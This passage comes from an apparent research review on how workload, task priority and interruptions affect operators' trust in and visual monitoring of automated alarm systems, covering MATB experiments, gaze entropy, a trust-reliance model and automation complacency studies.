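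A true alarm required students to click the red box, the green box and the gauge, so some of their time on the monitoring display was spent clicking rather than learning about the system. If students under load clicked faster once they had started, or looked away sooner afterwards, they would have spent less time on the display without missing any evidence about the alarm. Dwell time for the whole window cannot distinguish these possibilities from skipped checks.

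#### What load did to trust

Students filled in the trust questionnaire at the end of each block, after 40 alarms. The scores for performance-based trust were:

| Group | Easier tracking | Harder tracking | Bayes factor for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed tracking | 45.53 | 40.41 | 16.64 |
| Strict tracking | 42.82 | 42.82 | 1/4 |

Trust fell in the relaxed group by about one point per item on a 12-point scale when tracking was harder, while the strict group's average did not change. Both the thesis and the published paper reverse the overall averages, giving 44.18 for harder tracking and 41.62 for easier tracking. The group averages show that 41.62 belongs to harder tracking, as the text of both implies.

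Sato and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They expected load to lower trust in the strict group, whose instructions matched what people under load supposedly do anyway, but not in the relaxed group, who could keep watching the other tasks. The thesis made the same prediction for looking, workload and performance.

They then proposed that strict tracking had kept attention away from the signalling system, so load could not shift students' attention to or from it as freely. Dwell times give this explanation little support. Load reduced the time students spent looking at the gauges by no clearly different amount in the two groups, yet trust fell in only one. The strict group looked at the gauges for about 48 seconds less per block than the relaxed group, twice the reduction due to load, but average trust was almost identical, at 42.82 and 42.97.

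The evidence that strict priority removes the effect of load is also weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. The published statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly three points either way around the strict group's average change. The data are therefore compatible with a fall of three points, more than half the size of the relaxed group's. Sato and colleagues suggest training pilots to put one task first to protect their trust, but such training would rest on a null result from 17 students.

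In the experiment, load lowered performance-based trust overall, and priority altered this effect. These are not two separate findings, because the strict group's average did not change and both results rest entirely on the drop in the relaxed group. Their test statistics are identical (F = 6.50).

According to Sato, process-based trust averaged 47.97 with easier tracking and 44.18 with harder tracking, on a scale from 5 to 60. The Bayes factor of 23 is the experiment's strongest evidence that load lowers any kind of trust, and priority did not clearly alter the effect. Students may have felt less sure that they understood the system when tracking was harder. Purpose-based trust was also slightly lower under load, at 25.09 instead of 26.44 on a scale from 3 to 36, but this result was inconclusive.

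#### What the questionnaire may have picked up

Scores might also fall under load because of the questionnaire's wording. All 13 items mention performing well, as in "I understand how the automated aid will help me perform well." Students performed worse when tracking was harder, with average tracking error rising from 24.99 to 45.14 and slower responses to alarms. A student who felt that the block had gone badly might therefore agree less that the aid had helped, even if they didn't think it had given more false alarms.

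Load had no clear effect on scores on the Jian scale. Its statements are more directly about the system, for example whether it is dependable, and none mentions the operator's performance. This result fits this explanation but does not confirm it, because the Bayes factor was close to 1.

Students also used the same system in both blocks, and by the end of the second they had encountered 80 alarms, half under each level of load. If trust reflects everything people have seen, experience from the first block should make the two ratings more alike and hide part of the effect. Sato found no evidence that the order of the blocks mattered, although 34 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Experience can matter over a longer period. *Automation to Autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025) found that performance-based trust rose over three sessions while looking declined.

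### Interruptions

Experimenters can also increase operators' workload by interrupting them more often. In *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking*, Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024) replaced the fuel task with the MATB's radio task, in which people retune radios in response to messages. Half of the 40 students received 4 messages per 20-minute block and the others received 16. Each student completed one block with easier tracking and one with harder. The signalling system again gave 28 true alarms and 12 false ones.

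Students trusted less and looked at the gauges less when tracking was harder, as in the experiments by Karpinsky and colleagues. The number of messages had no detectable effect on trust. It did affect how students responded to the messages, since those with only 4 answered them faster when tracking was easier.

The extra messages added considerable work. Each took about 30 seconds, so the busier group spent up to eight minutes of the block on the radio task, compared with two minutes for the other group. Being busy therefore does not seem to lower trust by itself. A message interrupts students briefly, whereas the circle drifts continuously and they have to look at it again every few seconds. However, each student experienced only one rate of messages, and comparing different people is less sensitive than comparing the same people under two conditions, so the experiment could easily have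 missed a small effect of interruptions.

### Where the eyes went

A total viewing time leaves out the order in which people look at things. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, reanalysed the eye movements from the interruption experiment with two measures of how unpredictable they were. Stationary gaze entropy describes how widely people spread their gaze over the display:

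stationary gaze entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of looking at area i. With three areas, the score ranges from 0, if someone looks at only one, to 1.58, if they look at all three equally. A person who spent 86% of their looks on tracking and 7% on each of the other tasks would score about 0.72. With 90% on tracking and 5% on each of the others, they would score 0.57.

Gaze transition entropy describes how hard it is to predict the next look from the present one:

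gaze transition entropy = −Σ pᵢ Σ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

In this formula, pᵢⱼ is the probability that someone looking at area i will look at area j next. Someone who always went from the circle to the gauges and straight back would score 0, however much time they spent on each.

When tracking was harder, students concentrated their gaze on fewer places and moved between them more predictably. Stationary entropy was 0.58 with harder tracking and 0.72 with easier tracking, and transition entropy was 0.19 and 0.23. The Bayes factors for both differences were far above 100. More frequent messages raised both entropy measures. Cui and colleagues think that students who expected more messages looked over the whole display more often, since responding to 12 extra messages seems too little to produce the change by itself.

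When tracking was harder, students were much less likely to look away from the tracking window, but once they were looking at the monitoring display, they were about as likely to leave it as when tracking was easier. These probabilities suggest that they visited the gauges less often but stayed for about as many fixations each time. Missing visits between alarms matters less than missing them after an alarm, but Cui and colleagues did not separate these periods.

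The risk experiment pointed to a somewhat different change. Under load, a larger share of participants' eye movements went from the gauges back to the tracking task. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the risk experiment's two-task display and measure were different.

### Systems that never missed a fault

The signalling systems in the risk, priority and interruption experiments erred only by giving false alarms, so "70% reliable" means that 70% of alarms were true. Students could therefore discover errors only after an alarm, when a red light showed them where to look, and not by checking the gauges during silence.

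The system never misses a fault, so its reliability is unusually easy to judge even when operators are busy with another task. An operator who stops looking between alarms but still checks each one will see every error. Sato and colleagues left out misses because Karpinsky and colleagues had found no difference in trust or performance between systems that missed faults and systems that gave false alarms. But finding no difference in one study does not show that operators notice both kinds of error equally well.

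In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They divided their attention about equally among the displays, and their detection of failures hardly varied with reliability. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer failures when their workload was high.

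With a system that misses faults, load could therefore raise trust. Suppose a system misses 12 of 40 faults and never gives a false alarm. An operator who notices eight of the misses would put the hit rate at 28 in 36, or 78%. An operator under load who notices only four would put it at 28 in 32, or 88%. The true rate is 70%, so both would overestimate the system, the busier operator by more. The effect of load on trust found in the Old Dominion experiments may be specific to systems whose errors operators notice without looking for them.

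### Other kinds of load

Load can also come from the task a person shares with the automation. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), people worked with a robot on tasks of low, medium or high complexity. They trusted it more in the most complex tasks than in the simplest, though the evidence was marginal (p = 0.049). Within the complex tasks, trust tended to be highest when people's cognitive load was relatively low. A more complex shared task may make a robot's help more valuable but still leave an overloaded person less inclined to trust it. In the MATB, by contrast, the red box is no more useful to an operator when the circle drifts faster.

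Automation can also become worse or less helpful as load rises. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a version of the MATB in which three kinds of software agent could take over one task at a time. Trust was highest at a normal workload and fell for all three agents when participants were overloaded. Help with a single task may have been too little under overload, and one of the agents failed more often and responded more slowly under stress, so participants may have been right to trust the agents less. In the Old Dominion experiments, the signalling systems gave the same mixture of true and false alarms under both levels of load, so a change in accuracy cannot explain why trust fell there.

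## Does looking less lower trust, or does trust make people look less?

When tracking was harder, students in the task-priority experiment looked at the gauges less and trusted the signalling system less. But when Sato and colleagues pooled three experiments in their 2023 meta-analysis, people with higher performance-based trust looked at the monitoring display less.

Both findings can be true, because one compares the same people at two levels of load and the other compares different people. The table shows made-up figures for four operators.

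| Operator | Time on gauges, easier tracking | Trust, easier tracking | Time on gauges, harder tracking | Trust, harder tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 52 | 8% | 48 |
| B | 12% | 47 | 10% | 43 |
| C | 14% | 42 | 12% | 38 |
| D | 16% | 37 | 14% | 33 |

Every operator looks at the gauges less and trusts the system less when tracking is harder. But at either level of difficulty, the operators who trust the system most look at the gauges least. Across all eight pairs of figures, the correlation between looking and trust is −0.72, the reverse of the pattern within each operator. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

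Neither pattern establishes cause and effect. Harder tracking might reduce both looking and trust without either affecting the other. Operator A might look less because they trust the system highly, or something else might both raise their trust and make looking less necessary.

### Differences between people

The simplest explanation for the pattern across people is that those who trust a system see less need to check it. Many researchers rely on this idea when they use eye tracking to measure trust. According to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), they usually infer lower trust when a participant looks more often at the part of the display that shows the automation or its results.

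Inferring higher trust from less looking would have been wrong in the task-priority experiment. Students looked at the gauges less under load, but their trust scores on the questionnaire also fell. Dwell time can therefore be used to measure trust only when the people or conditions being compared have the same workload.

The meta-analysis found the negative correlation for performance-based trust but not for process- or purpose-based trust. This makes sense if people look at the gauges mainly to check the system's results. Pooling experiments helps because single experiments are too small to measure such a correlation well. With the 38 people analysed in the risk experiment, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.32 in either direction to be statistically significant. Pooling three experiments of that size would lower this threshold to about 0.19.

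Small samples may also explain why the wider literature looks divided. In Lee and Gutzwiller's 2025 review of 22 studies, about half found a negative link between trust and looking, and the rest found none. If the true correlation were −0.3, a study with 38 people would detect it only about 45% of the time, so such studies would split roughly evenly. If there were no link, only about one study in 20 would find one by chance, and half of those would find a positive one. The split is therefore better evidence for a modest negative link than it first appears, although the link may also exist only in some tasks.

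Results vary partly because studies count different things as looking at the automation. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) divided 48 drivers in a simulator into high-trust and low-trust groups by questionnaire score. The high-trust group paid more attention to videos unrelated to driving. By contrast, *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025), a simulator experiment with 34 people, found that those with higher trust looked at displays inside the car sooner, more often and for longer. Higher trust seems to go with more looking here, but looking at a screen in the car also means looking away from the road, where drivers can see how the automation is driving.

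Differences in skill could produce a negative correlation between trust and dwell time even if trust had no effect on looking. In the MATB, people who are good with the mouse need less time to find and click a faulty gauge, so their dwell time is shorter. They also perform better, which may raise their trust scores by leading them to agree more strongly that the automated aid helps them "perform well".

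Experiments that change a system's reliability give better evidence that people look less because they expect the system to be right. In the studies that Schuler combined, people checked alarms less often when more of the alarms were true. But among Schuler's own participants, checking declined without a detectable rise in trust.

### Changes over three sessions

People can also look less as their own trust rises. In their 2025 experiment, Sato and colleagues followed 75 people through three sessions of tracking and gauge monitoring with a 70% reliable signalling system. They described the system to some participants as automation and to others as autonomy, their term for systems that work without human input. In both groups, performance-based trust rose over time and participants looked at the monitoring display less. Process-based and purpose-based trust did not rise.

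Participants may have come to trust the system and so stopped watching it closely, but practice could have the same effect. People get faster at clicking on gauges, which shortens their dwell time, and better at the tasks, which may raise their scores on a questionnaire about performing well.

These results contradict the reduced-sampling hypothesis less directly than they seem to. Someone who looks at the gauges less in the third session than in the first has still seen far more alarms in total by the end. If trust depends on everything they have seen, it can keep rising even as they look less.

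Sato and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure can help operators calibrate their trust to the system's true capability. This is true only if trust began too low. If participants' trust already roughly matched the system's capability, the rise in trust would have made their calibration worse.

Trust in a system that often errs does not always grow with use. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) describes an experiment by Jackson and colleagues with a different task, in which people planned actions with an automated aid. The aid was either perfect or 70% reliable, and the imperfect versions either gave false alarms or missed events. Trust increased during the experiment only among people with the perfect aid.

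### How predictably people look

*Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed eye movements and trust ratings from an earlier MATB experiment by Sato and colleagues. People with higher performance-based trust had higher gaze entropy, meaning their eye movements were less predictable. Process-based and purpose-based trust showed no such relationship.

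This may be consistent with the meta-analysis, because people who trust the system could look at it less and still scan less predictably if they gave the time to another neglected task. Stationary entropy measures how evenly looks are spread across the displays. Most looks go to the tracking window, so moving looks there from the gauges lowers entropy, but moving them to a neglected task can raise it. Suppose one operator gives 80% of looks to tracking, 15% to the gauges and 5% to a third task, and another gives 80%, 10% and 10%. The second operator looks at the gauges less but has a higher entropy, 0.92 compared with 0.88.

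Tracking load could also explain the link between trust and entropy. Harder tracking made eye movements more predictable in the data that Cui and colleagues analysed, and it has lowered performance-based trust in several experiments. If the reanalysis combined blocks with easier and harder tracking, trust and entropy would rise and fall together even if neither affected the other. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* also reports that earlier attempts to infer trust from the location and pattern of eye movements gave inconsistent results.

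### A model in which use affects learning

Most of these studies look for a one-way effect, but trust and looking could affect each other. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, built a mathematical model of a similar loop. In their model, an operator supervises a process and can leave it to the automation or control it by hand. Each choice determines what the operator sees next, which changes the operator's beliefs and then the next choice.

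The model starts with a belief about the automation's capability. When operators can see how well the automation is working, their belief moves towards its true capability:

new belief = old belief + (true capability − old belief) ÷ b₁

When operators cannot see this, their belief drifts back towards where it began:

new belief = old belief + (initial belief − old belief) ÷ b₀

The values b₁ and b₀ are never below 1. A clear display has a b₁ close to 1, so the operator's belief moves almost immediately to the true capability. At a b₁ of 10, each step closes a tenth of the gap. This update is the delta rule with a learning rate of 1/b₁, except that the belief moves towards the automation's true capability instead of its latest output.

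Trust follows belief with a delay:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × new belief + random noise

If s is small, trust changes slowly. Self-confidence follows the same two rules, based on the operator's belief about their ability to control the process by hand. The operator switches to manual control once self-confidence exceeds trust by more than a threshold, θ, and switches back once trust exceeds self-confidence by more than θ.

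A simplified example, without noise, shows why the loop matters. Suppose an operator starts with 90% trust in the automation and a constant self-confidence of 50%. The parameters are b₁ = 2, b₀ = 50, s = 0.5 and θ = 27 percentage points, the values Gao and Lee used to fit their data. A fault then reduces the automation's capability from 90% to zero.

| Steps since the fault began | Belief | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence |
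|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% | +18 points |
| 2 | 23% | 45% | −5 points |
| 3 | 11% | 28% | −22 points |
| 4 | 6% | 17% | −33 points |

The operator takes over at the fourth step. If the automation then recovers fully, an operator who can watch it while controlling the process by hand goes back to it after 5 steps. An operator who can observe it only by using it goes back after 94 steps, because their belief rises only as the memory of the fault fades and their initial belief returns.

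Gao and Lee found the same contrast in their simulations. They suggest it may explain why trust recovered quickly after failures in some experiments but not in others. In an earlier study by Lee and Moray, for example, operators did not fully regain their trust in a pump's automatic control after the control became more reliable.

#### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 38 four-minute trials. Faults affected the automatic control in some trials and the manual control in others. Some participants heard continuous sounds linked to the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. Gao and Lee represented this difference by setting b₁ to 2 for the useful sounds and 10 for the noise.

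The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much people used the automation. Its simulated trust followed the participants' trust ratings, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. However, Gao and Lee chose the model's parameter values partly to fit the same data, so these figures do not show how well the model would predict the results of a new experiment.

The pasteurisation data cannot show what happens to people's beliefs about automation when they stop observing it, which is the part of the model that matters most for sampling and is the least tested. The automation was running at the start of every trial, so participants always had a chance to see how well it worked. Changing b₀ from 1 to 10 billion hardly altered the fit, even though an operator who stops seeing the automation would return at once to their initial belief at a b₀ of 1 and barely change their belief at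 10 billion.

### Looking as part of the loop

Gao and Lee classify automation that gathers information, such as an air traffic controller's radar, as observable whether or not the operator acts on what it shows. By this classification, an operator with low trust in a warning light could still learn about it. However, Gao and Lee did not design their model to explain how people sample warning systems.

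But a student with a joystick learns whether an alarm was true only by looking at the gauges. The loop can be extended to this case by replacing the choice to use the automation with the choice to look. Suppose the operator checks a random share, p, of the alarms, and that b₁ and b₀ are equal. The operator's estimate of how many alarms are true then settles, on average, at:

estimate = p × true share + (1 − p) × starting expectation

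Suppose also that operators check less when they think the system is better, and less again when tracking is harder:

p = L − 0.5 × estimate

Here L is 1 with easier tracking and 0.7 with harder tracking. If 70% of the alarms are true, three operators with different starting expectations end up as follows:

| Starting expectation | Alarms checked, easier | Estimate, easier | Alarms checked, harder | Estimate, harder |
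|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71% | 58% | 46% | 48% |
| 50% | 68% | 64% | 41% | 58% |
| 90% | 61% | 78% | 28% | 84% |

At both levels of tracking difficulty, operators with higher estimates of the system check fewer alarms, as in the meta-analysis. When tracking is harder, the two operators who began by underestimating the system check less and end up with lower estimates, as in most of the load experiments. The operator who began by overestimating it ends up with a higher estimate when tracking is harder. The same loop can produce a positive or a negative link between looking and trust, depending on who is compared with whom and what they expected beforehand.

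The effect of load in the table is large because an unchecked alarm moves the estimate back as strongly as a checked one moves it towards the truth. Unchecked alarms have much less effect with a b₁ of 10 and a b₀ of 50, the values for the noise condition in the pasteurisation plant. The same fall in checking, from 71% to 46% of alarms, would then lower the most pessimistic operator's estimate only from 67% to 62%.

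### What the students could have missed

The task-priority experiment is an unusual chance to test the reduced-sampling hypothesis, because Sato and colleagues changed how much students looked by varying both the instructions and the difficulty of tracking.

The strict tracking group looked at the monitoring display less than the relaxed group (10% of the time against 14%) but trusted the system about as much. This counts against the hypothesis, though the comparison is imprecise. The published effect size implies that individual trust scores had a standard deviation of about 13 points. With 17 students in each group, the difference between the two averages is uncertain by roughly nine points either way, so looking less could have lowered trust by several points without the experiment detecting it.

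The direction of the difference also changed with tracking difficulty. The strict group's average was 2.7 points below the relaxed group's with easier tracking, as the hypothesis predicts, but 2.4 points above it with harder tracking.

The students' responses to alarms are stronger evidence against the hypothesis. To deal correctly with a true alarm, a student had to find the faulty gauge. Trust fell under load only in the relaxed group, and this group made errors on 3% of true alarms, averaged over the two blocks. Even if every error had occurred in the block with harder tracking, these students would have dealt correctly with at least 26 of that block's 28 true alarms, on average.

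They probably checked nearly all the false alarms as well, because the red light looks the same whether an alarm is true or false. They might have noticed a pointer at the end of its scale in peripheral vision, so they may not have checked true and false alarms at exactly the same rate. But the evidence also favours load having no effect on errors in responding to false alarms (Bayes factor 1/3.37).

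The strict group missed more, making errors on 11% of true alarms, but it did not lose trust. The group that lost trust had seen almost everything.

The strict group's shorter dwell time was still long enough for checking alarms. Students in that group spent about 3 seconds on the monitoring display per alarm, compared with 4.2 seconds in the relaxed group, and a half-second glance can show whether a pointer has moved. The groups differed more clearly in response time. The strict group took 3.75 seconds to respond to a true alarm and 4.24 to a false one, compared with 2.42 and 2.48 in the relaxed group. Putting tracking first seems to have delayed most checks without preventing them.

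Skipping a few checks could not have changed a student's estimate much. For example, the pessimist in the previous table expects only 30% of alarms to be true and forgets quickly. If this student checked 94% of alarms instead of all of them, the estimate would fall from 70% to about 68%. The relaxed group's trust scores fell by 5 points on a scale from 5 to 60, about 9% of the range. The two scales are not equivalent, but the drop in trust looks too large to be explained by so few skipped checks.

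All of this concerns performance-based trust. Load also lowered process-based trust, but the two groups did not clearly differ on that measure, so comparing them provides no evidence against reduced sampling as an explanation for the drop. The high rate of correct responses applies to both kinds of trust.

### Could the scores reflect the students' own performance?

The questionnaire's wording may have led students who felt they had done badly to give lower scores, even if they hadn't missed anything. This explanation also fits the drop in process-based trust.

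The strict group's results also count against this explanation. The group fell far short of its tracking target in the harder block, while the relaxed group stayed fairly close to its own. The strict group had more reason to feel that the block had gone badly, yet its performance-based trust did not fall. But the researchers could not give students continuous feedback on their tracking, so the strict group may not have known how far it was from the target.

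Comparison with an aid whose errors actually increased might help distinguish a change in perceived reliability from a change in how people felt about their own work. In the experiment Yamani describes, errors lowered performance-based, process-based and purpose-based trust in the same way. If load made students think the system erred more often, we might expect their purpose-based trust to fall too. The task-priority experiment gave inconclusive evidence on whether it did.

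The most direct test would have been to ask students in the risk and task-priority experiments what share of the alarms were true. If their trust was lower but their estimate was unchanged, that would suggest their feelings or the questionnaire's wording explained the lower trust. A lower estimate would suggest that they had misjudged the system.

### How Sato and colleagues explain the result

Sato and colleagues write in the introduction to the task-priority paper that the causal relationships between attention and trust "remain largely unknown". In the discussion, they still argue that load deprives people of information, but they shift the emphasis from where people look to how much attention they have.

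On this account, load could shift attention more freely in the relaxed group, whose attention Sato describes as more "mobile". Dwell times offer little support for this, so the account must rely on a kind of attention that they do not measure.

Sato's thesis suggests that, to form a mental model of how the system behaves, operators have to notice its behaviour and also keep it in working memory, the short-term store people use while thinking. A student could look at a gauge, click on it correctly and go straight back to the joystick without remembering the alarm afterwards. This would explain how students in the relaxed group could deal with nearly every alarm and still lack the information to judge the system.

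It is a better explanation than missed looks, but it changes the hypothesis. Sampling too little would no longer be the problem, so a display that attracted more looks would not help. It also does not explain the strict group. Sato and colleagues propose that this group had less attention available for the system, which should have lowered its trust in both blocks. The data slightly favour no overall difference between the groups, but the Bayes factor of 1/1.67 is too close to 1 to be conclusive.

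### Why scarce information might still lower trust

Even if load did reduce what students learned or remembered, that alone would not make them trust the system less, because having fewer observations makes an estimate less certain but not lower. Load could lower trust if students started with low expectations of the system, since in Gao and Lee's model, people who lack information drift back towards their initial beliefs.

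The evidence is mixed on whether students start out pessimistic about the system. Performance-based trust rose over three sessions, as it would if they had started with too low an opinion of the system and gradually corrected it. But in the planning task that Yamani describes, trust in the 70% reliable aids did not grow. Participants in the risk experiment knew in advance that their system was imperfect, which could have lowered their expectations, but load did not reduce their trust overall. An experimenter could test this explanation by telling some people beforehand that most alarms are true and telling others that most are false. If the explanation is right, load should raise trust in the first group and lower it in the second.

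People might also dislike uncertainty and judge a system by the lowest reliability consistent with the evidence. Students left too few alarms unchecked for this to matter much. If 70% of alarms are true, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 54.2% with 38 checked alarms and 53.7% with 36. But if students under load remembered only 20 of the 40 alarms, the lower end would fall from 55% to 48%. Dislike of uncertainty could therefore explain a noticeable loss of trust only if load affected memory much more than it affected checking.

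Selective memory could also lower trust, if harder tracking made students forget true alarms but not false ones. False alarms may be easier to remember when tracking is difficult because each one needlessly takes the student away from the joystick while the circle drifts further. But a true alarm requires more clicks, so it interrupts tracking for longer and might be more memorable.

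## Why are highly reliable systems watched least, and what does that cost?

A higher workload lowered operators' trust in systems whose only errors were false alarms. When a system misses faults, operators may instead come to trust it too much, because they overlook many of its errors. Researchers call it complacency when operators monitor automation less often than they should and so miss its failures.

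### Constant and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the idea its first experimental support. They ran two experiments with 40 people in 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation. In the multitask version, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the system, and they had to step in when it missed a malfunction. The automation's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed high or stayed low for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

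After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four in five among participants whose automation's reliability kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability was constant.

High reliability cannot be the whole explanation, because the constant condition included automation that missed many malfunctions. Participants with changing reliability had a period of low reliability every 20 minutes, which may have kept them expecting more failures. Those with constant reliability had no such reminder. The level of reliability also matters. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews research in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people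 who monitored without automation.

If operators watch a better system less closely, much of its benefit disappears. Suppose 16 faults occur. A poor system misses seven, and its operator, who watches closely, catches four-fifths of those, leaving 1.4 undetected on average. A better system misses only two, but its operator watches less closely and catches a third of those, leaving 1.3. The operator of the better system has more time for other work, but the process is hardly any safer.

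### Why the other tasks matter

An operator with nothing else to do loses almost nothing by checking the gauges. When the operator must also control a circle with a joystick, each look at the gauges lets the circle drift, and the operator sees the result at once. The gauges are nearly always normal, so shifting attention from the automated task to the manual ones improves tracking immediately and hurts performance only when the automation fails.

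An earlier simulation of air traffic control fits this account. People watched for conflicts between aircraft, and those who had a computer aid that occasionally failed were no less alert and no worse at detecting conflicts than those without it. Their task was to monitor, so they had little to gain by looking elsewhere.

Eye tracking supports the idea that operators shift their attention away from reliable automation. In studies that Merritt and colleagues review, operators who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. But two attempts to prevent complacency by moving the monitoring task to the centre of the screen failed. A central position makes looking easier, but it doesn't make the operator expect to find errors.

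### When the automation fails only once

The automation in the 1993 experiments failed many times in each session, while a real system may fail once in months. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, therefore had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People who also had manual tasks were more likely to miss the failure than people doing a simple monitoring task. People also missed it more often when it occurred in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

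Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied reliability closer to that of real equipment. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. As reliability rose, their trust increased and their monitoring declined. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, especially on the displays that took the most mental work to monitor, and their monitoring got worse as they gained experience with the system.

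Bailey's earlier dissertation on these studies, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), also compares individuals. Operators who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and used it more often, monitored worse overall. This agrees with the negative link between trust and looking in the Old Dominion meta-analysis. As in that meta-analysis, some other difference between operators could explain both their trust and their monitoring.

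General trust in machines may also be a poor guide to who will stop watching. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would check various automated systems when busy. People who agreed more strongly that automation needs monitoring gave less complacent answers (a correlation of −0.42), but agreement with statements about using automation to relieve workload did not predict the answers. However, people were describing what they would do, and someone who says monitoring is important will probably also claim to do it often.

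### A missed failure does not prove complacency

In *Attention and complacency*, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) objected that none of the usual evidence showed complacency. An operator with several displays can look at only one at a time, so has to sample them. How often to check each display depends on how often something goes wrong there, how much harm it would do, and what the operator gives up by looking. A display that rarely shows a problem needs few checks, so even an operator who divides attention as well as possible will miss some failures that begin and end between checks.

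An operator can monitor perfectly and still miss a failure, or look far too seldom and catch one by luck. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and then show that the operator looked less often. Moray later called operators who sample at the best rate "eutactic" and those who sample more often "sceptical".

Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacency" because using it blames the operator. In a passage that the aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes in *Complacency*, they write that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

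A small calculation shows how strong the objection is. Suppose 16 gauge faults occur in ten minutes, and each clears itself after ten seconds. One system misses two of them and another misses seven. An operator who glances at the gauges every ten seconds makes 60 glances and finds every missed fault, so each glance has a 2 in 60 chance of finding one with the better system and a 7 in 60 chance with the poorer one. Suppose also that the operator earns 100 points for each missed fault found.

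| Cost of a glance | Average gain per glance, system that misses 2 | Average gain per glance, system that misses 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | +1.3 | +9.7 |
| 5 points | −1.7 | +6.7 |

Glancing more often than every ten seconds only shows the operator the same faults twice, and glancing less often doesn't change the gain from each glance. The best strategy is therefore to glance every ten seconds if that gain is positive and never if it is negative. If each glance loses the operator 2 points, the operator should watch both systems equally closely. If it loses 5 points, the best strategy is to ignore the better system's gauges, even though the operator will then miss all of that system's failures.

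The consequences are seldom this clear in a laboratory. Participants in the complacency experiments had to judge for themselves how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with a few seconds of poor tracking. Those who cared more about tracking than the experimenters did could look negligent even if they had attended to everything they thought important.

### Checking against a standard

Researchers have since compared operators' monitoring with explicit standards. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best sampling strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, as in the first row of the table above. When fitted to data from an earlier experiment, the model gave a higher monitoring cost for people with constant, highly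 reliable automation than for the others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is hard to explain if the automation's good record was making them complacent. They may have started with a poor strategy and slowly improved it.

This kind of standard is only as good as the costs it assumes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, used a standard that doesn't depend on them. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Participants could call up the readings behind a diagnosis before accepting it. The experimenters knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could count how many of these the participant had looked at.

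Participants generally looked at too few readings to verify the aid's advice. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it were mostly people who had checked least. Even so, some people who checked too little did not follow the wrong advice. Checking too little made the error more likely but did not make it inevitable, which is what Moray and Inagaki's argument would lead one to expect. (Some participants had met failures of the aid in training, a remedy that the next section covers.)

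This measure is a clear advance because it records what people looked at instead of inferring it from what they missed. It also avoids the circularity that Merritt and colleagues note in definitions of complacency that require an error to have occurred. But it judges operators against complete verification, which is not always the best use of their time. If an aid is nearly always right and a full check is slow, a person who looks at half the readings may be making a sensible compromise. Bahner and colleagues showed that people verify incompletely, but whether they verified too little depends on how serious a wrong diagnosis would be.

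### Near-perfect automation

In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) had 73 people supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Sixty-seven percent of participants noticed the false alarm, but only 34% noticed the miss.

About twice as many people overlooked the miss as overlooked the false alarm, close to the ratio of 2.5 in the supervisory control experiment described earlier. With 73 people, the 95% interval for the share who notice such a miss is 24% to 46%.

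Trust fell among participants who detected the automation's failures and rose among those who did not. Everyone used the same automation, so the difference came from what they noticed. When a system's errors are rare and easy to overlook, operators who see too little of the system find no errors and trust it more, contrary to the claim that seeing too little lowers trust.

Participants who detected the failures also looked at the centre feed more often and for longer. Those who noticed the false alarm scanned in a more complex pattern during the two minutes around it. But half of that period came after the alarm, so noticing the error may have changed how they scanned. The result therefore does not show that complex scanning helps people find failures.

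### When a warning replaces the search

A 192-person experiment in simulated air traffic control compared two kinds of automation. The first, a signalling system in the sense used here, highlighted pairs of aircraft in or near conflict, which participants then separated by hand. The second resolved conflicts itself. The automation failed only once, and the table shows how many people in each group missed that failure.

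| Automation provided | What failed | Share who missed it, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | – |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

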